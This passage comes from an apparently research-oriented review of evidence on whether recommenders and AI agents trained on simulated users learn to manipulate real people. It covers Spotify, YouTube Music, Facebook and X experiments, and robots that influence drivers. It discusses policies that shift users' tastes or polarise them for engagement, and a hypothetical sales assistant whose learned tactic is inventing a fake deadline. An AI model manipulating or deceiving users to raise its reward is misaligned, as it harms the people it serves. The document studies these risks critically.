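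AESim, a later simulator, models the search engine on AliExpress, another Alibaba marketplace. Its simulated customers were also trained by adversarial imitation. Its developers reported that results in AESim reflected the live performance of ranking policies better than standard accuracy scores did.

### A playlist policy with an uncertain result

*Automatic Music Playlist Generation via Simulation-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tomasi, Cauteruccio and colleagues, 2023) used a simpler simulated user at Spotify. A listener asks for a kind of music, such as indie pop, and the policy picks and orders tracks from a pool. The researchers randomly shuffled the songs in some real listening sessions, then fitted a model that predicts the probability that a given listener will finish a given track. The policy's reward was the sum of these probabilities over the playlist.

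In this model, a listener's response to one track does not depend on the tracks before it. The best policy is therefore to sort tracks by their predicted chance of completion, and an agent gains nothing by influencing the listener. The researchers expected their trained agent to do about as well as this sorting rule.

They tested both for a week alongside a random order, a rule that matched tracks to users by similarity, and Spotify's existing system. The test covered 2 million users and 4 million sessions. The table shows differences from the existing system, with 95% confidence intervals.

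| Measure per session | Sorting rule | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks completed | −2.9% (−39.4 to 33.6) | +10.2% (−26.8 to 47.1) |
| Share of started tracks completed | +10.0% (−6.5 to 26.5) | +5.4% (−14.8 to 25.6) |
| Skip rate | −5.5% (−18.8 to 7.8) | −7.8% (−23.5 to 7.9) |
| Session length | +13.1% (−12.0 to 38.1) | +8.9% (−19.0 to 36.8) |

None of these differences is significant. Tomasi and colleagues treat this as validation, because they had set out to show no significant difference from the existing system. But the intervals are consistent with the trained agent cutting the number of completed tracks by a quarter or raising it by almost half, so an equivalence test with any sensible margin would have failed. The intervals are surprisingly wide for a test of this size.

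The simulation was better at separating good policies from bad ones. The researchers scored the four new policies on a second simulated user, whose responses depend on how it responded to earlier tracks. The random order scored worst, the similarity rule did better, and the trained agent and the sorting rule scored highest, with almost equal results. The live results followed much the same order. This is a weak test of ranking, however, because two of the four policies were nearly identical by design and a random order is easy to beat. The researchers also rescaled the simulated scores to run from 0 to 1, so a transfer ratio can't be calculated.

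Tomasi and colleagues then trained another agent on the second simulated user. They predicted, by extrapolating from the first four policies, that this agent would do better with real listeners. Early tracks can affect the simulated user's later responses, so the agent could have learned to influence listeners during a session. They report no live test of this agent.

### Choosing which policies to try on new users

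Simulation can also help a company decide which policies to test live. *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues, 2024) describes this use at YouTube Music, which asks new users to select artists they like. A policy determines which artists appear as the user scrolls. Testing a bad policy live is especially harmful here because each person signs up only once.

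The researchers fitted the simulated users to records of earlier sign-ups. One network generated each simulated user's tastes, based on what earlier users had listened to in the weeks after signing up. Another predicted whether the user would select each artist and when they would stop. The simulated users then went through YouTube Music's real software on test accounts. Artists that many simulated users selected might have become more prominent for real users, but the researchers prevented this by storing the simulated data separately.

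They first tried a new policy that favoured artists the user seemed likely to select. The simulated users had been trained only on logs of the previous policy. The table shows changes relative to the previous policy for one region and one device type, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Evidence | Users | Artists selected | Artists displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live test | 134,000 | −0.76% (−5.05 to 3.04) | −1.25% (−3.57 to 1.07) |
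| Simulation | 200,000 | +1.36% (−0.11 to 2.83) | −1.02% (−1.74 to −0.31) |
| After launch | 500,000 | +1.17% (−0.03 to 2.36) | −0.78% (−1.15 to −0.41) |

The simulation matched the post-launch results more closely than the live test did, with transfer ratios of 0.86 for artists selected and 0.76 for artists displayed. But the post-launch figures compare two different periods, so they are accurate only if nothing else changed. The simulation's narrow intervals also don't account for errors in the simulator.

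The researchers also used simulation to set how much weight a policy should give to covering a wide range of artists. The existing weight was 0.1, and they simulated nine alternatives. Three of these then ran live:

| Weight | Change in artists selected, simulation | Change in artists selected, live |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +2.35% | +0.79% |
| 0.05 | +0.84% | +0.75% |
| 0.001 | +0.07% | −0.12% |

The order of the policies is the same in both columns. When Hsu and colleagues split the live data into three periods, as if each were a smaller test, the periods gave three different orders, and only one matched the full data. They suggest that large simulations can order policies better than small live tests.

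The evidence for this is weak. The confidence intervals for all three live changes include zero, and a random guess would order three policies correctly one time in six. For the number of artists displayed, the weight of 0.001 ranked highest in simulation, but 0.2 ranked highest in the live data.

Hsu and colleagues attribute the simulator's accuracy partly to the new policies being fairly similar to earlier ones. A learned influence strategy may not be. They also warn that if a simulator underestimates a policy, nobody will test it live and the error will stay hidden. They suggest running some policies live even though they look inferior in simulation. That is reasonable when the worst outcome is an unappealing list of artists, but not when the policy may be manipulative.

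### Predicting the results of past A/B tests

In *AlignUSER*, Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026) checked simulated customers against 55 past A/B tests from a food recommendation platform. They trained a language model to predict how a page would change after each action and to explain why a person's actual choice made more sense than the alternatives. The model then browsed under each strategy from the tests. The number of pages it visited had a higher rank correlation with the number real customers visited than earlier simulators' page counts did.

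A high correlation of this kind does not show that a simulator predicts effects, because it pools outcomes from all 55 tests. It could be high because the simulator reproduced which tests involved more browsing, even if it ranked the strategies within each test badly. The outcome is also ambiguous, since customers may visit more pages because they enjoy browsing or because they can't find anything they want to eat.

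The same team's *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) describes ContextSim, which gives each simulated customer a daily schedule with places, a budget and reasons to look at recommendations. It also reports that simulated results correlated with A/B tests, and that a recommender tuned on the simulated customers got more engagement from real ones. The engagement result is closer to a test of transfer, because the researchers chose the settings in simulation before trying them on people.

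*UserArena* compares the sizes of simulated and real effects. It tested two ranking policies that a large shopping platform had already compared in an A/B test, running each on 5,000 simulated shoppers and measuring the difference in clicks per item displayed. It then divided the simulated effect by the real one, which gives the inverse of the transfer ratio. The table gives both.

| Simulated shopper | Simulated effect ÷ real effect | Transfer ratio |
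|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B (small general model) | 0.004 | 250 |
| AlignUSER | 0.020 | 50 |
| Shop-R1 | 0.162 | 6.2 |
| Customer-R1 | 0.191 | 5.2 |
| STA | 0.297 | 3.4 |
| OPTD | 0.713 | 1.4 |
| GPT-6 Sol (large general model) | 1.576 | 0.63 |
| GPT-6 Luna (large general model) | 2.154 | 0.46 |

The five simulators from AlignUSER to OPTD were trained to imitate shoppers, and all understated the effect. OPTD, which the benchmark's developers built, came closest but still fell short by 29%. The two large general models overstated the effect, as the language model in Park and colleagues' experiments typically did. Depending on the simulator, a developer could conclude that the same change to a recommender does almost nothing or has twice its real effect.

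AlignUSER's low figure doesn't contradict the correlation that Bougie and colleagues reported, because that correlation concerned order, not size. *UserArena* also appears to have rebuilt AlignUSER on a smaller language model.

Predicting individual actions well did not guarantee an accurate estimate of the effect either. In single sessions, Customer-R1 matched the real shopper's next action almost as often as OPTD did (31.1% versus 32.0%, averaged over types of action), but its simulated effect was about a quarter as large. Li and Ji likewise found that simulations can give realistic answers but poor estimates of effects. However, all these ratios come from a single pair of policies, and *UserArena* gives no confidence intervals for them.

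### More sales, changed tastes or harm

Taobao's result is good evidence that training a recommender on simulated customers can change what real customers buy, and Spotify's agent did better with listeners than a random order. But published results are probably more favourable than typical ones. Company employees took part in all these studies, and a company has little reason to publicise a policy that failed or manipulated its customers. If 40 companies each tested a policy with no real effect, about one would find a significant improvement by chance, and outsiders might hear only about that one.

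A real rise in purchases could mean that the recommender found things people already wanted, made them want something new, or pushed them into purchases they later regretted. We can't tell which from these live tests, because they measured clicks, listening and purchases but not harm or changes in preferences.

Companies could look for preference shift by ending an ordinary A/B test with a stage in which both groups get the same randomly chosen items. Suppose 12% of people with the new recommender clicked on sports videos during the test, compared with 10% of the others. If the figures in the final stage are 10.8% and 10%, and the groups are large enough to rule out chance, part of the difference has outlasted the recommender. The items need to be random because an ordinary recommender uses each person's history, so it would keep showing the two groups different videos even if their tastes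 were the same.

Refunds and complaints can reveal some kinds of harm, but cancellation rates can be misleading, because a recommender that makes people dependent on it will probably reduce cancellations.

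## Experiments on whether feeds and recommendations change attitudes and tastes

In simulation, Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender polarised its readers to get more clicks, and Carroll and colleagues' recommender shifted its users' tastes to get more engagement. For the same thing to happen with people, three claims have to be true:

- The recommender changes what people see.
- What they see changes their attitudes or tastes.
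- The changed people engage more, because otherwise training would not reward the change.

Social scientists have run several large experiments relevant to these claims, especially the second. Most are about politics in the United States.

### Three ways to change what people see

Researchers can ask the platform to change its ranking for people who agree to take part. This works on phones as well as computers, and the platform's logs record which posts each person saw. But the researchers depend on the company for access, and the company may change other parts of the service during the study.

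Researchers can also change a feed without the platform company's help by using a browser extension, a small program that participants install. It intercepts the feed and reorders the posts before they appear. The extension works only where people can install it, usually in a computer's browser. It can only rearrange posts that the platform has already picked, unless the researchers add posts from elsewhere.

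The third option is to build a copy of the service. The researchers then control every recommendation, but participants arrive without their own account or history, usually for a single short visit.

Researchers can occasionally use a setting that the service already offers. X, formerly Twitter, lets users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they follow, so researchers can pay people to use one or the other.

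### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election

Academics worked with researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, on a joint project during the 2020 US election. The academics had the final say on the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

In one of the project's experiments, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some consenting users a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithmic one (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*). These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change.

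Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested the echo chamber idea more directly in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. For three months, Facebook showed some of the 23,377 users in the final sample fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning. These like-minded sources supplied 53.7% of what the control group saw and 36.2% of what the treated group saw. Sources with the opposite leaning supplied 20.7% for the control group and 27.9% for the treated group, which made up less than half of the difference. Sources with no clear leaning made up the rest.

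The researchers measured eight political outcomes, including extreme views, belief in false claims and affective polarisation, which is hostility towards the other party relative to one's own. Seven effects were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. On the eighth outcome, treated users' votes and views of candidates were slightly *more* consistent with their ideology, by 0.056 standard deviations, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

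Kasirzadeh and Evans's polarisation rule makes simulated readers click more on their own side's articles after seeing the other side's. One result of the Facebook experiment fits this rule. Treated users saw more from the other side, and they became more likely to engage with each like-minded post they saw. Their rate of commenting on and resharing these posts rose by 0.13 standard deviations. However, there are simpler explanations. Like-minded posts had become scarcer, and those that still reached the feed may have been the most appealing. Total engagement with like-minded sources fell, so Facebook would not have gained clicks from them this way, at least during the three months.

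Researchers also dispute what Guess and colleagues' experiment shows. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had temporarily changed Facebook's algorithm around the election, which reduced the amount of untrustworthy news in people's feeds. The experiment's comparison group therefore saw a feed somewhat different from Facebook's normal one. Random assignment still makes the comparison fair for those months, but the result may not apply to the algorithm Facebook runs at other times.

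### Reordering hostile posts on X

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed the tone of people's feeds instead of the political leaning of their sources. Their browser extension sent each participant's X feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. A post that expressed at least four counted as hostile.

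The 1,256 participants were Democrats or Republicans whose feeds were at least 5% political, and they took part in the summer of 2024, during an election campaign. After three days with unaltered feeds, the treatment ran for a week in two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. In one, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed, and the treated group saw 91.2% fewer of them than the control group. In the other, it added hostile posts that matched the participant's politics, taken from other participants' feeds, which increased exposure by 23.1%.

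Participants rated their warmth towards people in the other party from 0 to 100 degrees. The table shows the effects, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth, in a survey inside the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Warmth, in a survey after the experiment | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
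| Anger, in a survey inside the feed | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |

Both effects on warmth after the experiment only just reached significance, so either may well be an overestimate. But they come from different people and point in the predicted directions. If the true effects are equal in size, pooling them gives about 2.3 degrees, with an interval from 0.8 to 3.8. Piccardi and colleagues compare the effects to about three years of the long-term growth in hostility between US parties, but nobody measured whether the effects lasted. The changes in anger and sadness were no longer detectable in the survey after the experiment.

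Participants were unlikely to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, because 74.2% reported that the extension had no noticeable effect on their experience of X.

The study found no clear evidence that hostility increases engagement. People engaged more with political posts than with other posts, but hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. If that holds generally, an algorithm that maximises engagement would favour political posts, but not hostile ones over moderate ones. Adding or removing hostile posts had no significant effect on reposts, likes or time spent on X.

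### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The previous experiment used a ranking rule that its researchers wrote. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the algorithm that X ran in the summer of 2023. The study randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Before the study, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could estimate the effect of switching the algorithm off for the first group and on for the second.

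The table shows the effects in standard deviations. For the attitudes in the middle four rows, a positive number means a more conservative or pro-Kremlin position.

| Outcome | Switched on | Switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
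| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the algorithm on had a significant effect in every row except the last, and switching it off had no significant effect in any row. Of the people who switched to the algorithm, 25.2% considered the investigations unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

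Gauthier and colleagues trace the effect to the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed more conservative posts, more posts by political activists, and 58% fewer posts from news organisations. People who had switched to it were more likely to start following conservative activists. The share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was then 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Those accounts would stay in a person's feed if they later switched the algorithm off. This could explain why switching it off changed so little, and perhaps also why Guess and colleagues found no effect on Facebook and Instagram.

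The explanation is plausible but unproven, because people had chosen their original feed. Those on the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the two groups to have similar backgrounds, but the groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much they wanted to control what they saw. A stronger test would randomly assign new users to a starting feed and later switch a random half of them.

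The effect also seems to differ from the polarisation in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, where left-leaning and right-leaning readers moved apart. On X, Republicans and independents became more conservative while Democrats hardly changed. The sample was too small to firmly establish this difference between the groups, but the pattern suggests that the algorithm's content persuaded people who were already receptive to it.

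### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. Their four experiments had 8,883 participants in total. In the first three, participants watched an opening video and then chose up to four more, each from a list of four recommendations. Two of the four recommendations agreed with the video they had just watched on the balanced version of the site, compared with three on the slanted version. The average visit lasted 23 minutes.

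The slant raised the share of liberal videos in liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowered it in conservatives' choices by 12 points. Nearly all of the effects on policy attitudes were indistinguishable from zero. Two exceptions came from the same minimum-wage experiment, where the slanted version made conservatives 0.03 points more conservative on a scale from 0 to 1, and moderates who began with a conservative video 0.05 points more conservative.

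The researchers argue that 23 minutes is a long exposure, since the median persuasion experiment in the journal they reviewed lasted 101 seconds. But most of what people watched was the same kind of material on both versions. A difference of 6 to 12 percentage points over four choices means that the slanted version replaced only a quarter to a half of one video per person. The opening video, which the researchers could switch completely from liberal to conservative, did affect moderates' attitudes. The videos could evidently persuade people, but adding one like-minded recommendation to each list changed too little of what they watched to have much effect.

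The fourth experiment tested a different fear, the "rabbit hole", in which a recommender offers ever more extreme videos. Participants watched a fixed sequence that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The researchers again found no substantial effect on attitudes. They had to construct the sequences by hand because YouTube's real recommendations did not escalate and were, on average, slightly more moderate after an extreme video.

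Other researchers have studied YouTube with automated accounts, which are very simple simulated users. According to Liu, Hu and colleagues, one study found that recommendations became only slightly more extreme as the accounts followed them. Another found that YouTube soon stopped recommending extreme videos to accounts that had switched to moderate ones. Automated accounts are well suited to showing what a recommender offers, but they have no attitudes for it to change.

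### Ratings and repetition

The political experiments provide little evidence about changes in taste, such as coming to prefer one kind of music or film. Smaller experiments have tested two assumptions about taste built into many simulators.

A person's rating may reflect the ratings they have been shown as well as what they like. In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) showed people a rating that a recommender had supposedly predicted for them, then asked them to watch a television programme or read a joke. People who saw a higher predicted rating gave higher ratings themselves, even when the researchers had made the prediction up. A recommender that learns from such ratings would partly be learning from its own predictions. But the experiments don't show whether people enjoyed the programme or joke more or only reported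 a higher number. Observing what they chose later, with no ratings shown, would help to distinguish the two.

The second assumption is that tastes stay fixed while the recommender learns them. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested this in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* by having people read the same 50 comics in one of two orders. The comics came from five series, ten from each, covering family life, the office, gags, conservative politics and liberal politics. For 40 people the series alternated, while 38 people read all ten comics from one series before starting the next. Participants rated each comic from 1 to 9. If tastes were fixed, the order should not have affected the ratings.

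Comics scored higher when the series alternated, by 0.57 points for liberal politics, 0.45 for conservative politics and 0.29 for family life. The differences for the other two series were not significant. Among daily comics readers, however, all five series scored higher when the comics came in blocks.

These results are less certain than they look, because the researchers calculated the confidence intervals by resampling single ratings, although each person gave ten ratings per series and some people rate more generously than others. The reported spread of total scores implies that people's averages had a standard deviation of about one point. With that variation included, the average difference over all five series was 0.30 points, with an interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.8. The researchers also report significant results for three series from a test that shuffled whole participants between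 the groups, but these are hard to reconcile with so much variation between people.

The evidence for a difference between daily and occasional readers is even weaker. Each subgroup had only 16 to 23 people, and no one rated any comics beforehand. Ratings for all five series moved together in each subgroup, so a few generous raters in one group could have produced the pattern.

Even if the effect of order is real, it may have been temporary boredom. Liu, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that few people read 50 comics in one sitting. Boredom would still matter for simulators. If simulated users come to like whatever they see often, a recommender gains engagement by narrowing what it shows. The same strategy would lose engagement with real users if repetition bores them.

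### Why the results differ

The table compares the political experiments. Differences in attitude are in the units that each study used.

| Experiment | Change in what people saw | Length of treatment | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Chronological feed instead of the algorithm | 3 months | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues | A third less from like-minded sources | 3 months | None detected |
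| Piccardi and colleagues | 91% fewer hostile posts | 1 week | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 23% more hostile posts | 1 week | 2.5 degrees colder towards the other party |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm switched on | 7 weeks | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on policy and news |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm switched off | 7 weeks | None detected |
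| Liu, Hu and colleagues | One more like-minded video in each list of four | 23 minutes | Mostly none detected |

Duration can't be the main explanation, because the two longest treatments had no detectable effect, while a one-week treatment had one. It may still matter for influence that takes years to build, which none of these experiments could detect.

The dose of relevant material is a better explanation. Cutting like-minded sources by a third removed about 51 posts a day from the average treated user's feed, but only about 7% of what the median US user saw on Facebook was political. If the same was true of the missing posts, the treatment removed three or four like-minded political posts a day. By a similarly rough estimate, Piccardi and colleagues' participants saw about 15 fewer posts a day, and the extension had selected those posts for their hostility.

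The kind of content may matter as much as the amount. A researcher quoted by Science Media Centre Spain argues that changing people's ideological exposure often does little, whereas targeting animosity has a measurable effect. This fits the results so far, but the experiments also differed in platform, year and type of participant, which could explain the results instead. A proper test would randomly assign users of one platform to have either hostile posts or an equal number of civil posts with the same political leaning removed from their feeds.

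The experiments also differ in whether researchers added material or removed it. Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content because increasing it might have harmed participants, and they warn that an increase could have had a larger effect. The experiment on X supports this, since switching the algorithm on changed attitudes and switching it off did not. But removing hostile posts did change people's feelings. Perhaps removal works when the material sustains a feeling from day to day, but not when people have already formed an opinion or followed the accounts that support it.

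Most participants in the Facebook experiments had used the platform for years, so the algorithm had already had plenty of time to affect them. Experiments on such users estimate what happens when the algorithm's influence stops, whereas a simulation starts with new users and shows what happens when that influence begins. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that the effect depended on how long people had been on Facebook, but they say new users need a separate study.

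Finally, some outcomes change more slowly than others. Switching on X's algorithm changed opinions about current events but not partisanship. People can form a view of a new criminal investigation within weeks, while their loyalty to a party may go back decades. But slow change can't explain every null result, because warmth towards the other party changed within a week in Piccardi and colleagues' experiments.

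### No effect found, or an effect shown to be small

"No significant effect" means something different in each of these studies. Nyhan and colleagues can rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on all eight of their main outcomes, which is 3 points on a 0 to 100 attitude scale with a standard deviation of 25. This bound excludes the mass radicalisation that some critics feared, but a 3-point effect on every user of a large platform could still decide a close election.

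The effect of switching X's algorithm off is also known to be small. The estimate for policy and news attitudes combined was 0.02 standard deviations, and its P value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. If switching off had fully reversed the effect of switching on, the estimate would have been about −0.12, well outside that interval. The asymmetry between the two groups is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

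The experiments on the copy of YouTube could reliably detect effects as small as 0.02 to 0.04 on the scale from 0 to 1, or 2 to 4 points out of 100. They can therefore rule out a large immediate effect of the extra slant, but not an effect of about one point per visit, which could add up for a daily visitor if it didn't fade between visits.

Piccardi and colleagues suggest that any effect of hostile posts on engagement is probably small, but their data on reposts are better described as inconclusive. People who saw more hostile posts reposted 1.07% of what they saw, compared with 0.52% in their control group. The difference was not significant, but a doubling of reposts would matter a great deal to a platform.

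These limits apply to averages, which could hide a strong effect on a few people. Nyhan and colleagues ran 272 tests for differences between subgroups and found none that was significant after correction. However, they could only test groups they had thought to define, such as strong partisans. An algorithm that learns from each user's clicks could identify susceptible people from behavior that surveys don't record.

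### How far this is from the simulated claim

None of these experiments ran a policy that had learned to change its users in order to increase its reward. Nyhan and colleagues, Piccardi and colleagues, and Liu, Hu and colleagues all wrote their own ranking rules. A fixed rule, such as one that adds a like-minded video to every list, doesn't test different sequences, detect which ones work on a particular user, or reduce clicks now to increase them later.

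The other two studies did test algorithms that platforms had built to keep people engaged. X's algorithm increased engagement and changed opinions, so it is the closest match to the claim from simulation. But the change in opinions could be a side effect of showing popular posts. To confirm the claim, researchers would also need to show that users became more engaged because their opinions had changed, and that the algorithm had learned to take advantage of this.

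There is little evidence on that last step. On the copy of YouTube, more slanted recommendations made one group of moderates stay 7.3 minutes longer and another leave 4.9 minutes sooner. The second group had started with a conservative video, which may not have suited them. A recommender trained on data from such people might learn to match their existing views rather than change them.

No transfer ratio can be calculated for any of these experiments, because nobody had simulated the same interventions beforehand. Researchers could still do so now by cutting like-minded sources by a third for simulated Facebook users, or switching simulated X users from one feed to the other, and comparing the results with what happened to people. A simulator would fail the first comparison if its users became less politically hostile when they saw fewer like-minded posts, and would probably fail the second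 if its users returned to their old opinions as soon as the algorithm was turned off. Researchers should use simulated users that developers have not already adjusted to fit these results.

A direct test would repeat the simulation with human readers on a purpose-built news site. One group would get articles from a policy trained on simulated readers, as in Kasirzadeh and Evans's experiment. A second group would get the same articles in random order, and a third would get articles from a policy that optimizes only for the next click. At the end, everyone would choose from the same random set of articles. If the simulation's result holds for people, left-leaning readers in the first group would then pick more left-wing articles than those in either of the other groups. If the first two groups chose alike, the order of the articles, and therefore the policy's long-term planning, would have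 made little difference. To limit the risk to participants, the researchers could replace politics with a less important rivalry, such as one between two sports teams.

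## Finding out why a strategy weakened or failed with people

A policy that sways simulated users but hardly affects people may have exploited a simulator artifact. Other problems can produce the same result, and researchers should rule them out first. For example, if the policy rarely used its key tactic on people, their lack of response is weak evidence about whether the tactic works. The table lists the possible reasons in the order to check them.

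| Possible reason | Sign |
|---|---|
| The policy didn't deliver the strategy | The key tactic appears in far fewer human conversations than simulated ones |
| The study was too small | The confidence interval includes both zero and effects large enough to matter |
| The participants differed from the people whose data shaped the simulator | The simulator also mispredicts participants in the comparison condition |
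| People left | More people leave under the learned policy, especially just after the tactic |
| People noticed and adapted | The effect shrinks over repeated encounters, while newcomers still respond |
| The simulated response was an artifact | People respond differently from simulated users at the same point in the same conversation, even on a first encounter |

More than one reason may apply, so researchers should finish the list even if they find a problem early on.

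### Adjusting for delivery

The first check measures what health programme evaluators call implementation fidelity, the degree to which people deliver a programme as intended. *A conceptual framework for implementation fidelity* (Carroll, Patterson et al., 2007) argues that evaluators must measure fidelity to understand how and why a programme works.

Suppose a sales assistant raised purchases by 20 percentage points in simulation but by 2 points with people (95% confidence interval −1 to 5). Its key tactic was to invent a deadline when the customer asked about the price. It did this in 95% of simulated conversations but 30% of human ones.

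The researchers should first repeat the software check from before the replay. If the tactic again appears in 95% of simulated conversations, the software is working, and real customers asked about the price less often. In that case, the simulator overestimated how often the tactic would come up, but its estimate of how well the tactic works may still be accurate.

Dividing the human effect by the delivery rate gives an estimate of the effect in conversations that included the tactic:

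2 / 0.30 = 6.7 points

Dividing the ends of the interval in the same way, and treating the 30% as exact, gives −3.3 to 16.7. The calculation uses an identity from *Model-assisted complier average treatment effect estimates in randomized experiments with non-compliance* (2021): the overall effect equals the effect among people who receive the treatment because of their assignment, multiplied by their share of the sample. For that share to be 30% here, the comparison assistant must never invent a deadline.

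It also requires what the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls the exclusion restriction, which here means that customers who never heard about the deadline must have bought as often, on average, as they would have with the comparison assistant. A learned policy can easily violate this assumption because training may have changed much more than one tactic. If the rest of the policy raised purchases by 2 points in conversations without the deadline, the effect in conversations with the deadline would be 2 points. If it lowered purchases by 2 points in those conversations without the deadline, perhaps by driving customers away before they asked about the price, the effect would be 11.3 points.

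*OpenCollab* (2026) uses the same division for teams of AI coding agents that don't always follow their assigned structure. Paired runs can show whether the teams that ignored the structure still performed differently from a single agent. This is harder to check with people, because a participant can't repeat a first conversation under a different condition.

The adjusted result neither confirms nor refutes the strategy, because its interval includes both zero and a large effect. Dividing scales the estimate and its interval equally, so it cannot make a non-significant result significant. The interval does give some evidence about the effect's size, because it lies below the 21.1 points that the same calculation gives for the simulation (20/0.95). If the policy affects purchases only through the tactic (the exclusion restriction), the tactic works less well on people than in simulation, even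 when the policy delivers it. But if the rest of the policy lowered purchases by 2 points, the human interval would extend to 21.3, and an effect as large as the simulated one would remain possible.

The original 2 points may still be the more useful figure for a company deciding whether to deploy the policy unchanged, because if customers seldom ask about the price in ordinary use, the tactic will seldom come up. *Inference of Sample Complier Average Causal Effects in Completely Randomized Experiments* (2023) notes a similar argument that the unadjusted effect may matter most for policymaking, since people generally can't be forced to take a treatment.

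As in a tactic experiment, researchers should not simply drop the conversations without the deadline, because people who ask about the price are probably already closer to buying. *Multiply robust estimation of causal effects under principal ignorability* (2020) uses a different assumption, which would allow a comparison with control customers who have similar recorded characteristics. But the records may not capture how ready someone was to buy.

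A new experiment could avoid both assumptions by randomising later in the conversation. Whenever the policy is about to mention the deadline, the software would choose at random between that message and a neutral one, so all the customers compared would have reached the same point. Only 30% of conversations would get that far, so detecting a 6.7-point effect with 80% power would take about 5,800 conversations, assuming 40% of customers buy after the neutral message.

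### Different participants and missing ones

If the study was too small, researchers can use a larger sample or a more precise outcome measure. If the participants were unusual, researchers can reweight the results towards the people whose data shaped the simulator, or recruit more people like them.

A policy can depend heavily on whose behaviour the simulator copied. In *i-Sim2Real*, Abeyruwan, Graesser and colleagues (2022) used repeated rounds of simulation and practice to train a robot to keep table tennis rallies going with a particular person. With new players, it kept about 70% of its performance on average, while a robot trained for only one round kept about 30%.

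Dropout can bias a comparison even if each group loses the same number of people, because different kinds of people may be leaving each group. In their follow-up survey on political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues found no difference in how many people returned after talking to AI and to human persuaders. They still reweighted the data and calculated bounds for the missing answers, and AI kept its advantage under both checks.

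### When people learn to anticipate the system

A single conversation gives people little chance to adapt, so the best evidence on adaptation comes from robots that people encounter repeatedly. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022) tested a self-driving car in a driving simulator. The car tried to slow down other drivers, for example by merging in front of them. It planned each encounter rather than learning by trial and error, and its fixed model of the driver assumed that the driver would respond in whatever way earned the most points.

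Participants earned points for making progress without crashing or leaving the road. They met the car 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. Online, 45 people watched the start of each encounter and chose whether to yield or pass. Another 10 drove with a steering wheel and pedals.

By the last encounter, the online participants were passing the car more often than at first, and the in-person drivers were getting further along the road. The online roundabout was an exception because people had rarely yielded there to begin with. The in-person drivers had practised until they reached expert scores, so the change probably wasn't just better driving. Repeated encounters with an ordinary car would have been a firmer baseline.

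Sagheb and colleagues then tried to preserve the influence by making a robot less predictable. Eleven people walked back and forth across a room while a drone crossed their path, 25 times with each of two versions of the drone. One version always backed off when a person came within a fixed distance. The other earned extra reward for keeping people uncertain about its aims, so it varied that distance.

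The unpredictable drone spent less time reversing to let people pass than the predictable drone did. However, the predictable drone's loss of influence across the 25 crossings was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The experiment therefore supports the claim that unpredictability increased influence, but is weaker evidence that it kept people from adapting.

A later paper, *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025), separated the effect of modelling people's adaptation from the effect of merely acting erratically. Twenty people drove alongside three simulated cars, encountering each one 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. The first car used the fixed driver model, and the second used the same model but added random noise to its movements. The third continually estimated the driver's current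 strategy and how its own actions were changing that strategy.

All three cars influenced drivers at first, but only the one that modelled adaptation kept its influence. Random noise did not help. Drivers found the adaptive car the hardest to predict, though, so unpredictability may still have contributed to its success.

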